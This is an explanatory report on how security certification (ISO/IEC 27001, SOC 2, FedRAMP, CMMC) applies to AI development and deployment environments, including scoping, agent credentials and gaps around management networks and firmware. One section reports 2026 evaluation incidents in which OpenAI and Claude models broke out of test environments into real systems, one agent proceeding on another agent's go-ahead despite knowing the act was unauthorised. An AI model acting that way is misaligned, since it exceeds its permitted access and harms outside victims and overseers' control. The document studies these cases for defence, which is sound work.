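# Certifying the Security of AI Development and Deployment Environments

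## What a security certificate says and who stands behind it

In security certification, an independent body examines a system, site or organisation against written requirements and formally states that it meets them. Government departments and buyers of cloud services use certification because they cannot inspect every supplier themselves. Outsiders face the same problem with developers of advanced AI models. When a developer tells a customer, a government or an insurer that thieves cannot get at its models, the outsider cannot see the machines or a list of the people with access, and may have no way of learning that a theft has happened. The outsider therefore needs some other evidence that the claim is true.

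A security certificate would describe an AI development and deployment environment, which consists of the computers, networks, software, buildings, suppliers and people involved in training, testing and running a model. A developer trains a model by running large amounts of data through a cluster of specialised chips, often for months, and adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the output improves. Training software saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals so that a crash does not lose the whole run. When training ends, staff test the model and copy its weights to the servers that answer users' requests, often in rented data centres. The weights are therefore stored in many places at once, and anyone who copies them from one of those places can run the model without the developer's rules or monitoring. Some attackers would rather steal the training methods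 or users' conversations, or quietly alter a model before its release.

### Controls, catalogues, baselines and overlays

Security professionals divide protection into controls. A control is a single measure that a rule can require of an organisation, such as approval by two people before anyone gains access to the weights. A catalogue is a long list of controls from which others choose. The best-known American catalogue is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-53), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards laboratory. It sorts controls into families, such as access control, audit and accountability, and configuration management, and adds optional strengthenings, called enhancements, to many of the controls. The control on access enforcement has fifteen numbered enhancements. The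 second is "dual authorization", the two-person rule, which also appears in the entries on changes to a system's configuration and on the protection of audit logs.

Many entries in the catalogue contain blanks. The control on penetration testing, in which hired testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, is a single sentence that leaves blank how often to test and which systems to test. Somebody has to fill in such blanks before the control requires anything definite. FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance*, from the programme through which the US government vets cloud services, fills some of the catalogue's blanks. It specifies that a company must check its policy on user-installed software "continuously" and that a user's identifier must show whether the user is a contractor or a foreign national. In 2026, however, the programme withdrew most of the values it used to prescribe and told providers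 to set their own, according to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*. Two companies can therefore have the same control but very different protection, and a reader has to look at the values to know which company is safer.

A baseline is the set of controls that everyone in a given class must meet, and it is usually a small part of the catalogue. FedRAMP (2026) publishes the baseline for Class B, the lowest of its full classes. That baseline's access-control entries omit separation of duties, least privilege and dual authorization. Leaving them out is defensible for a cloud service that handles little of value, but an AI developer could meet the whole baseline and still let one engineer acting alone copy the model weights.

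The usual remedy is an overlay, a documented set of additions and changes that adapts a general catalogue to a particular kind of system. An overlay for AI environments might require dual authorization whenever weights leave storage, and name the training cluster where the catalogue leaves the target of penetration testing blank. No AI-specific standard of this kind is generally accepted yet.

### Certification and its relatives

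People use "certified" loosely for at least five different things. In the strict sense, certification is a third party's formal statement that a defined object meets defined requirements. An attestation report is an auditor's opinion on claims that a company's management makes about its own controls; it has no pass mark, so the customer has to read it and decide. An authorisation is an official's decision to use a system and accept the remaining risk. A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful, and a legislature may make a certificate one of the conditions for it. A self-declaration is a company's own claim, sometimes with legal penalties if it is false.

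Confusing these acts causes practical problems, as happened with FedRAMP. For years it called its result an "authorization", and many people inside and outside government wrongly concluded that the whole federal government had accepted the risk of using the service. The law defines a FedRAMP authorization as a certification that a product has completed the programme's process, and in 2026 FedRAMP changed the name to "certification" to match. Each agency still decides for itself whether to grant an authorization to operate.

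The distinction matters for AI because an official may have good reason to authorise a system with known weaknesses, for instance when a ministry badly needs the model and can isolate it. A government's use of a model is therefore weak evidence that the developer protects the weights well.

### ISO/IEC 27001

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write this standard. It sets requirements for an information security management system, the routines an organisation uses to identify its risks, choose controls against them, check whether those controls work and correct them when they don't. An annex lists 93 reference controls. The organisation records in a "statement of applicability" which of these it adopts and why it leaves out the rest. It also defines the scope, the exact sites and systems the certificate will cover.

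A certification body, usually a commercial firm paid by the organisation it audits, carries out the audit in two stages. It first reviews the organisation's documents and readiness, then examines the organisation's practices. If satisfied, it issues a three-year certificate and returns at least once a year for a shorter audit. The certificate names the organisation, the standard, the scope and the dates, but the auditor keeps the reasoning behind it in its files.

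An accreditation body examines whether certifiers are competent and impartial. In Britain this body is UKAS, which assesses certifiers against another standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. To accredit certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001, a newer standard for how organisations manage AI, UKAS set up a technical committee to define good practice, contracted specialists, and sent its own people to watch certifiers conduct audits in Britain, the United States, China and India. In September 2025, seven certifiers were close to finishing the accreditation process and twelve more had begun. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate concerns the management of AI in general, so it would not by itself show that a developer's weights are hard to steal.

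Unaccredited firms can sell certificates, so careful buyers look for the accreditor's mark. Even with the mark, an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is better evidence that a company has a working process for managing security than that its controls would stop a particular attacker, because the company's own risk assessment largely determines how strong those controls are.

### SOC 2

SOC 2 comes from the accounting profession. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) writes the criteria, which fall under five headings: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is compulsory. The company's management describes its system, names the controls it relies on and asserts in writing that they satisfy the criteria. An independent accounting firm tests that assertion and gives an opinion. State boards license the accountants, and other accountants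 review the firm's work every three years under an AICPA programme.

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type II report covers their design and operation over a period, commonly three to twelve months. To check the two-person rule for access to weights, an auditor preparing a Type I report would read the procedure, look at the access system's settings and conclude that the system required two approvals on that date. For a Type II report, the auditor would also sample access requests from the whole period and check that two people had approved each one. If three requests in the sample had only one approval, the report would list them as exceptions, and the auditor would decide whether they were serious enough to qualify the opinion.

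A company that advertises "SOC 2 compliance" may therefore hold a report with a page of exceptions, and customers usually see the text only under a confidentiality agreement. FedRAMP's rules for Class A, its entry class, show how an experienced reader treats such a report. The programme accepts a SOC 2 Type II from the past twelve months but requires the complete report, verified documents about the audit engagement and, where one exists, the "bridge letter" in which management vouches for the time since the audit period ended. Providers must also explain each security decision afresh, because merely pointing to the report "is not particularly helpful".

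### FedRAMP

FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, lets many US agencies rely on one examination of a cloud service. NIST writes the catalogue of security controls, and FedRAMP adds its own rules, most recently in the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which took effect in July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026) explains that the Low, Moderate and High impact levels became Classes B, C and D, with Class A below them for providers working towards a higher class.

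For now, FedRAMP uses two certification methods. The older one, Rev5, uses the SP 800-53 baselines. The newer one, 20x, uses "key security indicators", which are short statements of outcome such as restricting network traffic or logging changes. It calls for automated checks of each indicator, at least two for Class C and four for Class D. FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) sets 11 June 2027 as the last day for new Rev5 applications. 20x has little history, since FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification under it only on 2 November 2026.

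A provider first lists its service in a public marketplace. It then assembles a package that describes the service and records how it meets each rule, and it must have verified the contents itself within the previous seven days. For Classes B to D, it adds an independent assessment less than three months old. On the first of two paths, FedRAMP reviews the package and decides. On the second, which exists only for Rev5, a sponsoring agency must also have signed its own authorisation to operate. The assessor now has a smaller role on the first path, because FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* guidance for assessors abolishes the separate assessment report and the overall recommendation. The assessor's findings go into the provider's own record instead, and FedRAMP makes the judgement.

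The provider chooses and pays the assessor, which FedRAMP defends as saving taxpayers money. Several rules are meant to keep assessors honest. An assessor needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA) under ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, and A2LA requires a firm to spend at least a year in its programme before seeking FedRAMP's recognition. After that, FedRAMP (2026) requires a favourable check by A2LA every year and a full reassessment every two years. A firm that has advised on a service may not assess it for two years, and a firm that loses its recognition twice cannot get it back.

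### CMMC

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification covers companies that supply the US Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense). The department writes the programme's rules but takes the security requirements from other sources. Level 1 protects routine contract information with 15 requirements from the federal procurement rules. Level 2 protects "controlled unclassified information", sensitive but not secret, with the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171. Level 3 adds measures from SP 800-172 against advanced attackers.

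*Recapping CMMC Level 2 Considerations for Government Contractors* (Greenberg Traurig, 2025) explains that Level 2 was designed so that, depending on the contract, a company either assessed itself or hired an authorised outside assessor to check the same requirements. A private non-profit organisation, The Cyber AB, accredits those assessors. *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates* (Host, 2026) reports that it had authorised 103 of them by May 2026. The assessment results in a status in the programme that is valid for three years, provided that the company affirms its compliance every year.

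The second phase of the programme, due on 10 November 2026, would have made outside assessment a general condition for contracts that involve controlled information. On 13 July the department suspended it, citing the burden on small businesses. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* stresses that the suspension is narrow, since all 110 requirements still bind contractors. A task force has since outlined reforms, but the pause was still in force when small contractors testified to Congress on 18 November, as MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking* reports. For now, the department relies on self-assessments and a limited number of checks by its own staff. A Level 2 status from 2026 may therefore rest only on the company's self-assessment, and anyone who reads one has to ask who did the assessment.

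A company can also hold a status despite known security gaps. According to the Department of War's *About CMMC*, a company can obtain a conditional Level 2 status with some requirements still unmet, if it meets them within 180 days. FedRAMP used to keep similar repair plans but has replaced them with a list of accepted weaknesses, reasoning that providers mostly used the plans to leave weaknesses unfixed for a long time.

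### The argument in five premises

If certification is to answer the outsider's question about an AI developer, an argument of roughly this form has to succeed:

1. The object can be bounded. Someone can state exactly which systems, sites, people and suppliers the certificate covers, and the weights stay inside that line.
2. Common requirements can be stated that are enough. An environment that meets them would withstand the attackers the reader worries about.
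3. Evidence can show that the environment meets the requirements.
4. The result stays true long enough for someone to rely on it.
5. The assessor is competent and independent.

Together, these premises imply that a reader of the certificate has good reason to believe the developer's claim. The inference from conformity to security depends mostly on the second premise. An assessor can correctly find that a developer meets every requirement, yet a spy can still steal the weights if the requirements omit the measure that would have stopped him.

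The four schemes differ in which premises they support best. ISO/IEC 27001 gives strong support to the fifth premise through accreditation, but leaves much of the second to the organisation's own assessment of its risks. SOC 2 lets management decide most of the first two and is strongest on the third, at least in a Type II report. FedRAMP and CMMC set their requirements centrally, though CMMC has for now dropped most of its outside check on the fifth. All four schemes have difficulty with the fourth premise. SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, wants CMMC to depend less on assessments at a single point in time, and FedRAMP is turning to automated checks to address the same difficulty.

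All five premises also have to be true. For illustration, if a reader gives each a 90% chance of being true and treats them as independent, the probability that all five are true is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. A scheme that looks respectable at every step can therefore still justify only fairly modest confidence at the end.

How much confidence a certificate must provide depends on who relies on it. An insurer with many clients can use a certificate that is merely correlated with fewer losses, but there are so few frontier developers that the insurer has little claims history to show whether that correlation exists. A government that fears a single theft by a foreign intelligence service gains much less from a correlation that holds on average, and needs the second premise to be very nearly true. The following sections test the premises against actual standards, laws and incidents, starting with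 the boundary.

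## Which systems the certificate covers

A certificate applies only to what is in its scope, so the company and the assessor must agree on the scope before any controls are tested. This may take an afternoon for a payroll system, but it is harder for an AI development and deployment environment, which spans several companies' property and has one set of weights passing through most of it.

### The parts of an AI environment

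*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft of NIST's Special Publication 800-239, divides an AI data centre into four zones. The computing zone contains the specialised chips that train and run models, and the fast networks between them. The data storage zone contains training data, checkpoints and finished models. Staff, users and outside data come in through the access zone, where a gateway receives users' requests and passes them to the right servers. Administrators use the management zone to configure machines, assign permissions and watch for intrusions. They can also restart or reprogram a server without going through its operating system, so an intruder who takes over the management zone has a way into the other three.

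The zones describe functions and do not correspond to particular buildings or companies. A single training run can span several sites. Guo and Tomlinson give the example of Microsoft, which links distant data centres with dedicated fibre-optic cables to train one model across them. A certificate that lists street addresses could cover the data centres at both ends of such a cable but omit the cable itself.

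The draft is also narrower than its title suggests. Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computers, which they call the "AI data center" for short, and leave the site perimeter, buildings, power and cooling systems, supply chain and staff to a companion project. That is harmless in a draft, but a certificate that used the term this way could be titled "AI data centre" and cover neither the guards nor the vetting of technicians. Attackers can exploit all the omitted parts. A technician can pull out a disk, a supplier can ship a server with altered firmware, and someone who gains control of the cooling can stop a training run.

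Much of the work of building a model happens outside the data centre. Researchers' laptops hold the credentials (passwords and digital keys) that give access to the cluster. Code repositories contain the training methods, which are worth stealing, and anyone who can change the code can change the next model. Developers test models in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers where a model can run commands without affecting anything else. Developers often rent the machines for this work from a cloud company, and they hire outside evaluators, who use their own systems to build or run tests.

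One way to set the scope is to include every system that would let someone who controlled it copy the weights, alter them or switch off the protection around them. This test includes the laptops and the repositories but excludes the canteen's payment terminals. CMMC's scoping rules similarly cover systems that hold controlled information and systems that only protect it, such as a log server.

The test has no natural stopping point. It leads from the cluster to the service that checks staff logins, then to that service's own suppliers, and on to the makers of the chips. A developer can shorten the list of covered systems by separating its networks. If the customer-support network has no route to the weights, the assessor needs to check only that the separation works. Defence contractors do this under CMMC by keeping controlled information in a small separate network, known as an enclave.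 Separation helps much less with suppliers the developer depends on. For those, the developer can only state what it relies on them to do and obtain evidence that they do it.

### How the schemes draw the line

Under ISO/IEC 27001, an organisation must consider how its work depends on other organisations, but it chooses the boundary itself and describes it in a short scope statement. The wording can be exact. A certificate that Schellman, an American certification firm, issued to the telecoms company Lumen is "limited to" the management system behind a handful of named services, including colocation (renting out data-centre space for other companies' machines). It cites version 20.0 of the statement of applicability, dated April 2026, and lists the locations over seven pages.

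A company can choose a broader scope. Schellman's certificate for Microsoft covers the Azure cloud and other online services "including their development, operations, and infrastructure". The standard therefore allows an AI developer to certify the systems on which it trains models. But the developer has to ask for this and pay for an audit of systems that change constantly and that few of its customers have asked about.

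A SOC 2 report covers the system as management describes it. The description sets out the services, infrastructure, software, people, procedures and data, and the auditor's opinion covers nothing else. Nearly every software company depends on someone else's data centre, so management also has to decide how the report treats subcontractors. It can use the "inclusive" method, in which the auditor also tests the subcontractor's controls and the subcontractor signs its own assertion. Under the more common "carve-out" method, the auditor doesn't test those controls, and the description lists what management assumes the subcontractor does.

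When a developer rents its servers and carves out the cloud company, its report may list as an assumption that the cloud company keeps strangers out of the server halls. A careful reader then also needs the cloud company's report and has to check that it covers the same halls in the same period. Assurance does not pass automatically from one company to the other in either direction. The software firm Unless, which runs on Amazon's cloud, correctly tells customers in its *Company policies* that Amazon's certificate does not certify Unless "by association".

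FedRAMP's minimum assessment scope, introduced in 2025, requires a provider to include everything likely to handle federal customer data or likely to affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Model weights are not federal customer data, and copying them from a research cluster would not expose agencies' documents, so the risk of theft is no reason to include the cluster under this rule. Tampering is a closer case, because someone could alter a model during training so that it later leaks federal documents. An assessor could argue on that ground that the training systems belong in scope, depending on how they interpret "likely".

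### What developers' certificates cover

OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) is unusually clear about scope. It lists eight enterprise products, including ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding assistant Codex and the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. It marks which of three audits cover each product: SOC 2 Type II, ISO/IEC 27001 and a related privacy standard. Six of the eight have all three. Two further entries, separate versions of ChatGPT and the API for government, have FedRAMP approval at the Low and Moderate levels. The government API has its own endpoint, the network address to which customers send requests. The list contains no training cluster, checkpoint store or research system.

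OpenAI's *Trust Portal* describes the ISO/IEC 27001 certificate in the same terms, as covering the services behind the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu. The latest SOC 2 report covers 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026, and customers can read it after logging in.

Anthropic's public documents follow a similar pattern but give less detail. Anthropic lists ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 on a help page about commercial products such as Claude for Work and its API. Texas vets cloud services for its state agencies. The entry for Claude in the Texas Department of Information Resources' *Texas Risk and Authorization Management Program Certification* (2026) places both the enterprise product and the API inside Anthropic's "production environment", which a SOC 2 auditor has assessed. "Production" usually means systems that serve customers, as opposed to those for research and testing. For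 the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) gives the standard and the date but no scope. According to Anthropic, Schellman issued that certificate under accreditation from the American national accreditor. Public sources therefore show who certified Anthropic's management of AI, but not which of its systems the certifier examined.

These documents do not show whether an auditor has examined either company's training or research systems. Some controls, such as staff vetting and the login system, serve a whole company, so an auditor who tests them for the product also learns something about the security of the research systems. A full SOC 2 description may also mention systems that a public list of products omits. But an outsider who wants to rely on a certificate needs evidence that it covers the training systems, and neither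 company has published any.

The scope is narrow because certificates were developed to serve buyers. A hospital or bank that buys ChatGPT Enterprise wants to know whether its own documents are safe there, and a certificate for the product addresses that concern well. The theft of weights from a research cluster would hurt the developer and perhaps the public, but it would not expose those documents, so the hospital or bank has little reason to demand an audit of the cluster. Somebody else would have to ask for it, such as a government, an insurer or a customer that fears an altered model.

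### One set of weights from training to customer

Suppose a developer trains a model on its own cluster and sells access to it through an API that runs in a rented cloud. The developer's SOC 2 Type II report and ISO/IEC 27001 certificate cover only the API product.

| Stage | What is there | Who controls the systems | Does the product certificate apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | The weights, changing at every step | The developer's research staff | No |
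| Checkpoint store | Many saved copies, some nearly as good as the final model | Research staff and storage administrators | No |
| Evaluation | A full copy on the test servers; the model's commands run in a sandbox | The developer, an outside evaluator or both | No |
| Cloud host | A copy on the servers that answer customers | The developer runs the software; the host runs the buildings and hardware | Yes, for the developer's part |
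| Customer endpoint | Requests and answers, but no weights | The developer, up to the point where the customer connects | Yes, up to that point |

The certificate covers the production systems that serve customers, but not the research systems that hold the weights before they are transferred into production. The copies in both places are identical, so a thief has no reason to prefer the certified one. As a hypothetical example, if the yearly chance of theft is 1% from production and 10% from the research systems, and the two are independent, the chance of losing the weights is about 10.9%. Halving the production risk lowers this only to 10.5%, whereas halving the research risk lowers it to 6%.

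Alteration raises a different problem. The product auditor might check that the file on the production servers is exactly the one the developer approved for release. If somebody tampered with the weights during training, the approved and production files still match, and the auditor correctly reports no exception. Guo and Tomlinson sensibly recommend that a person give final approval before a model goes into production, but the approver also needs some assurance about what happened to the weights earlier, and the product certificate doesn't provide it.

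The cloud host's certificate fills part of the gap. A certificate like Microsoft's covers the buildings, the hardware and the host's own staff, and would do so for a rented training cluster. It does not cover what the developer does inside the rented space, so the host breaks no rule if the developer leaves a checkpoint store open to every employee. Guo and Tomlinson describe shared data centres as a three-way "Trust Dilemma" in which users want their data private, the model's owner wants the weights safe, and the operator has to protect the building's systems from whatever the other two run on them. Each can hold a valid certificate for its own part even if nobody has checked that the parts are secure together.

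### The evaluation incidents of 2026

The sandbox in the example usually contains no weights, which stay on the test servers while the sandbox carries out the model's commands. A certificate that covered only the systems holding the weights would leave out the sandbox. In 2026, two developers disclosed incidents that began in test environments of this kind.

In July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, and the models got beyond the company's research environment, where the tests were running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also took control of an application that a customer was running at Modal, a cloud company. OpenAI (2026) had reported in an earlier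 notice that the models entered four accounts on four other services during the same incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI missed several warnings beforehand.

OpenAI says that the incident affected neither customer data nor the working of its products. It dates the first unauthorised activity by agents in its research systems to May 2026, within the period of its latest SOC 2 report. The incident does not necessarily contradict the report, because the report's list of products does not mention those research systems. An auditor could have tested every control on the listed products and correctly found them all in order while models were misusing the research systems.

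The same incident shows how much a product can differ from a research system in the same company. OpenAI ran this evaluation without its public products' safeguards, partly to measure what the models could do without them. It later found that the public ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold. A favourable finding about the product would have been poor evidence about the test environment, even though similar models ran in both.

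Anthropic's case involved the responsibilities of two companies, Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that owned the evaluation environment. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, the earliest in April, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations unconnected to the tests. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The tests ran on separate infrastructure with no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data.

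A certificate for Anthropic's products would not have covered Irregular's environment. Even if Irregular had held its own certificate, the assessor might have checked only whether outsiders could get in. The error lay in what the two firms understood about who had closed which connection. A scope statement should therefore name, for every connection between two organisations, which one is responsible for it and which one checks it. ISO/IEC 27001 already requires organisations to consider their dependencies on others, so an assessor has a basis for asking about these connections.

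Anthropic concluded that evaluation environments, including those of outside vendors, increasingly need the same standard of security as any other system in which its models run. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to the public, and users to secure "the systems they control". Dividing duties by control is a good starting point because it makes those who can fix a system responsible for securing it. But outside evaluators fit none of the four groups well, unless they count as users, and in Anthropic's case the trouble began in the evaluator's environment.

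These incidents seem relevant to certifying security, even though neither account is about an outside attacker or stolen weights. They matter less to a reader who cares only about theft, but OpenAI's models gained full administrator rights over one of its research clusters, and a human thief with those rights would be well placed to look for weights or for credentials that lead to them. The victims also suffered real break-ins, whatever the cause. It seems reasonable to add a question to the test for scope: could a model acting from this system do damage elsewhere? Sandboxes and evaluators' systems would then be covered even when they hold nothing worth stealing.

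With that addition, an assessor can draw a boundary around an AI environment, and the first premise holds in a qualified form. The boundary encloses property of several companies, so no single developer can give an assessor access to all of it. The certificate has to draw on evidence from the cloud host and the evaluator, and its scope should name both. None of the public documents from OpenAI or Anthropic describes such a boundary.

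### Agents with credentials

A scope also covers people, and it is no longer obvious whether AI agents should count among them. These agents are models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves, and developers give them accounts and credentials. An agent that can read the checkpoint store could copy a checkpoint as easily as an engineer could, so an assessor has to decide which rules apply to it.

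If the agent is a user, the rules on accounts apply. It gets its own identity, only the rights its task requires, and a log of what it does. These rules fit fairly well, although they assume that an account belongs to one person whom the company can question afterwards. Hundreds of copies of one model can work at once, and if they share an account, the company cannot tell from the log which copy did what.

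If the agent is a tool, the rules on software apply. A person tests it before use, approves changes to it and answers for the results, which has the advantage of keeping responsibility with a human. But those rules are mostly written for programs that do roughly what their owners set them to do, and OpenAI regards the July incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed".

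Guo and Tomlinson choose the third answer and say that agents' autonomy makes them "insiders" too, alongside employees and contractors. This describes the danger better than the other two answers, since an insider is someone with legitimate access who may misuse it. It is less useful for choosing controls, because background checks, employment contracts and the threat of prosecution restrain people but have no effect on a model. Limits on access, separation of duties and monitoring work on both.

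An assessor can apply both the rules for accounts and the rules for software to the same agent, and can use the idea of the insider to help estimate how much harm the agent could do with its access. How a scheme classifies agents directly affects one rule, which requires two people to approve access to the weights. If a scheme treats agents as ordinary users, an engineer could make a request, an agent could approve it, and the record would show two approvals.

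A requirement for two approvals should say that both must come from people. In OpenAI's account of the July incident, one agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part, but an approval that one agent can get so easily from another is not much of an independent check.

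Agents also affect which systems fall inside the boundary. A developer can give an agent a new credential in seconds and so connect two systems that the scope statement treats as separate. To determine what the environment contains, an assessor should ask for a list of agent accounts as well as staff accounts, showing who is responsible for each account and which systems it can access.

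## Where general security standards fit AI environments and where they do not

Once assessors know which systems to examine, they need requirements to assess them against. The obvious candidates are the security standards they already use, and AI developers already hold certificates or reports under some of them. The second premise is that an environment that meets the requirements would withstand the attackers the reader worries about. Whether this is true depends largely on whether those standards are good enough for an AI environment.

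One argument for using existing standards is that an AI cluster consists of computers in a building, with accounts, administrators, networks and disks that security staff have decades of experience protecting. *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends that AI data centres implement existing research and standards for their technical requirements. NIST's draft *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* similarly arranges its advice on AI under the headings of NIST's general framework for managing cyber risk. The agenda for a workshop that NIST held in July 2026 lists a talk by Tom Green of the University of Bristol on adopting a general assessment framework from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre for an AI supercomputer.

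IAPS, an AI policy think tank, takes the opposing view in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, arguing that AI data centres have "unique vulnerabilities" and no security standard of their own. SecurityWeek reports that the company Lava Labs takes a middle position. Lava Labs found that old and new data centres carry largely similar risks, but thinks AI changes how easily an attacker can exploit a weakness and how far the damage spreads.

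These claims conflict less than they seem to. A catalogue as long as SP 800-53 can contain a suitable control for almost any threat, but a company can still apply that control in the wrong place or not at all. It is therefore useful to ask which threats a company would leave open if it followed the general standards in the usual way.

### Three gap analyses

A gap analysis compares existing protection with the threats to a particular kind of system and lists what is missing. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, is the gap analysis that deals most directly with standards. It surveys widely used standards, including SP 800-53, SP 800-171, ISO/IEC 27001, SOC 2 and the Cloud Security Alliance's lists of controls. For each, it examines where the standard's assumptions fail in a data centre that a single company owns and uses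 only to train frontier models. These assumptions concern how the systems are built, where security rules can take effect and what defenders can see.

The foundation's main finding is that the common standards "were not designed to secure the AI training context", though it says they work well in the environments they were written for. The foundation looked only at single-owner training centres, which keeps the analysis manageable but leaves out rented clusters and the servers that handle user requests. It expects including those to complicate the problem, so its list of gaps is probably a minimum.

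In their draft for NIST, Guo and Tomlinson instead compared AI data centres with the supercomputers on which scientists run simulations. NIST had published a threat analysis for supercomputers in 2024 and then drafted an overlay of security controls for them. If AI data centres are similar enough to supercomputers, NIST can reuse much of that work and concentrate on the differences. Guo and Tomlinson found differences in hardware, software, storage and workflow. An AI data centre also answers requests from many outside users and exchanges data with outside systems, which exposes it to more attacks.

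The draft describes fourteen groups of threats and challenges and six groups of possible remedies. It does not map each control in the SP 800-53 catalogue to the threats it covers. The draft is therefore good evidence about what can go wrong in an AI data centre, but only indirect evidence about whether a given standard would prevent it.

For the IAPS report, Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich drew on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They focused on attacks that are specific to AI hardware, require a state's resources, or fall between the responsibilities of several suppliers. Expert judgement is a reasonable source on such attacks because victims rarely disclose them and may never notice them. It is less reliable for estimating how often they happen, and specialists in an unusual attack may consider it more urgent than others would.

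The evidence in all three papers is mostly analysis of documents, system designs and opinions, rather than counts of break-ins at AI clusters. But the three teams used different methods and all raised concerns about the networks administrators use, hardware tampering and the theft of weights, so these gaps are unlikely to be artefacts of one method.

### Controls that carry over

Many of the requirements in general security standards need no AI-specific version. The Foundation for American Innovation regards many families of controls as directly applicable. Most of the measures Guo and Tomlinson recommend would be familiar to a bank's security team, including encryption, strict account management, logging, and checks on every access request. An assessor can use the same test for a research cluster as for a payroll system to check whether a company closes the accounts of departing staff. Staff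 vetting, visitor records, and written plans for handling a break-in also need little change.

The foundation's own advice relies on this. As an interim measure, it recommends starting from the "high-impact" baseline, the strictest of the three that NIST draws from SP 800-53, and then recording where an AI cluster needs something extra or different. The foundation, which has made the most detailed criticism of the standards, is therefore proposing an overlay on an existing catalogue, which is close to what defenders of the standards want.

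The familiar controls also matter a great deal. An intruder who can log in with a stolen password does not need to tamper with a chip. A developer that fails an ISO/IEC 27001 audit probably cannot keep out ordinary criminals, let alone a foreign intelligence service.

### Internal traffic and the management network

Companies usually monitor their networks at the edge. A firewall controls what enters or leaves, and inspection software checks the permitted traffic for signs of an attack. This protects a company well if an intruder's important actions cross the edge.

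During training, most of the traffic moves between accelerators, the specialised chips that do the calculations. Tens of thousands of them each work on a share of the task and constantly exchange results so that all of them continue from the same weights. To keep this fast, engineers let one machine read or write another's memory directly, without involving the operating system, so security software that runs there cannot monitor those transfers. The Foundation for American Innovation concludes that the usual points for inspecting traffic and enforcing rules "simply don't exist" in the networks between accelerators.

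Monitoring that checks only traffic volume can miss an intruder copying a model from one internal machine to another. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. The weight updates that accelerators exchange in a single training step can be about as large, so copying the whole model may add no more traffic than one extra step.

Large model weights take a long time to steal if the developer limits the speed of its outbound connections. Copying out two terabytes would take more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second, compared with about 27 minutes at 10 gigabits per second. IAPS calls weights "uniquely defensible assets" partly for this reason, and Guo and Tomlinson note that some high-security centres could limit the rate at their gateways. Perimeter controls are therefore still useful, but they have to limit how much data leaves as well as inspect traffic.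 A low rate limit is impossible on a link between two sites that train one model together, because that link has to carry training traffic at full speed. There the developer has to rely on encryption and strict control of the machines at both ends.

A limit on the main connection also does little to protect the weights if they can leave through another network. Administrators manage a server remotely through its baseboard management controller, a small separate processor. Companies normally restrict administrators' accounts in the operating system and record what they do there, but these controls miss anything done through the management controller, which bypasses the operating system. Someone who takes over the controller can change how the server starts and install new firmware, the built-in software that runs a device.

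Guo and Tomlinson cite research that found several weaknesses in these controllers, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that gave full remote access, and routes from the controller into the server. Because administrators reach a whole cluster through the same management network, a single break-in there can spread from one machine to thousands. IAPS lists management networks among the routes a thief could use to exfiltrate weights.

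Most of the remedies are old. The foundation advises companies to treat the management network as "Tier-0", a label for systems that, if compromised, give an attacker control of everything else. It says they should isolate the network, harden the paths to the controllers and monitor the network where they can. An assessor could ask for all of this under existing controls on privileged access. But general standards do not direct the assessor to these controllers, and a company can show good control of administrators' accounts without mentioning the controllers.

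### Firmware and checkpoints

To keep software trustworthy, a company normally lists what it runs, installs updates promptly and scans for malicious code. If an intruder gets in, staff wipe the machine and reinstall its software. This routine cleans a machine only if all the code an intruder could have altered is on a disk that the operating system can read and erase.

Much of the software in an AI cluster runs outside the operating system. Accelerators, network cards and storage controllers run their own firmware, which starts before the operating system and has extensive rights over the machine. Guo and Tomlinson warn that malicious firmware can remain after staff reinstall the operating system and even replace the disks. As a defence, they prefer a hardware root of trust, a component that nobody can alter and that checks each layer of software before it runs.

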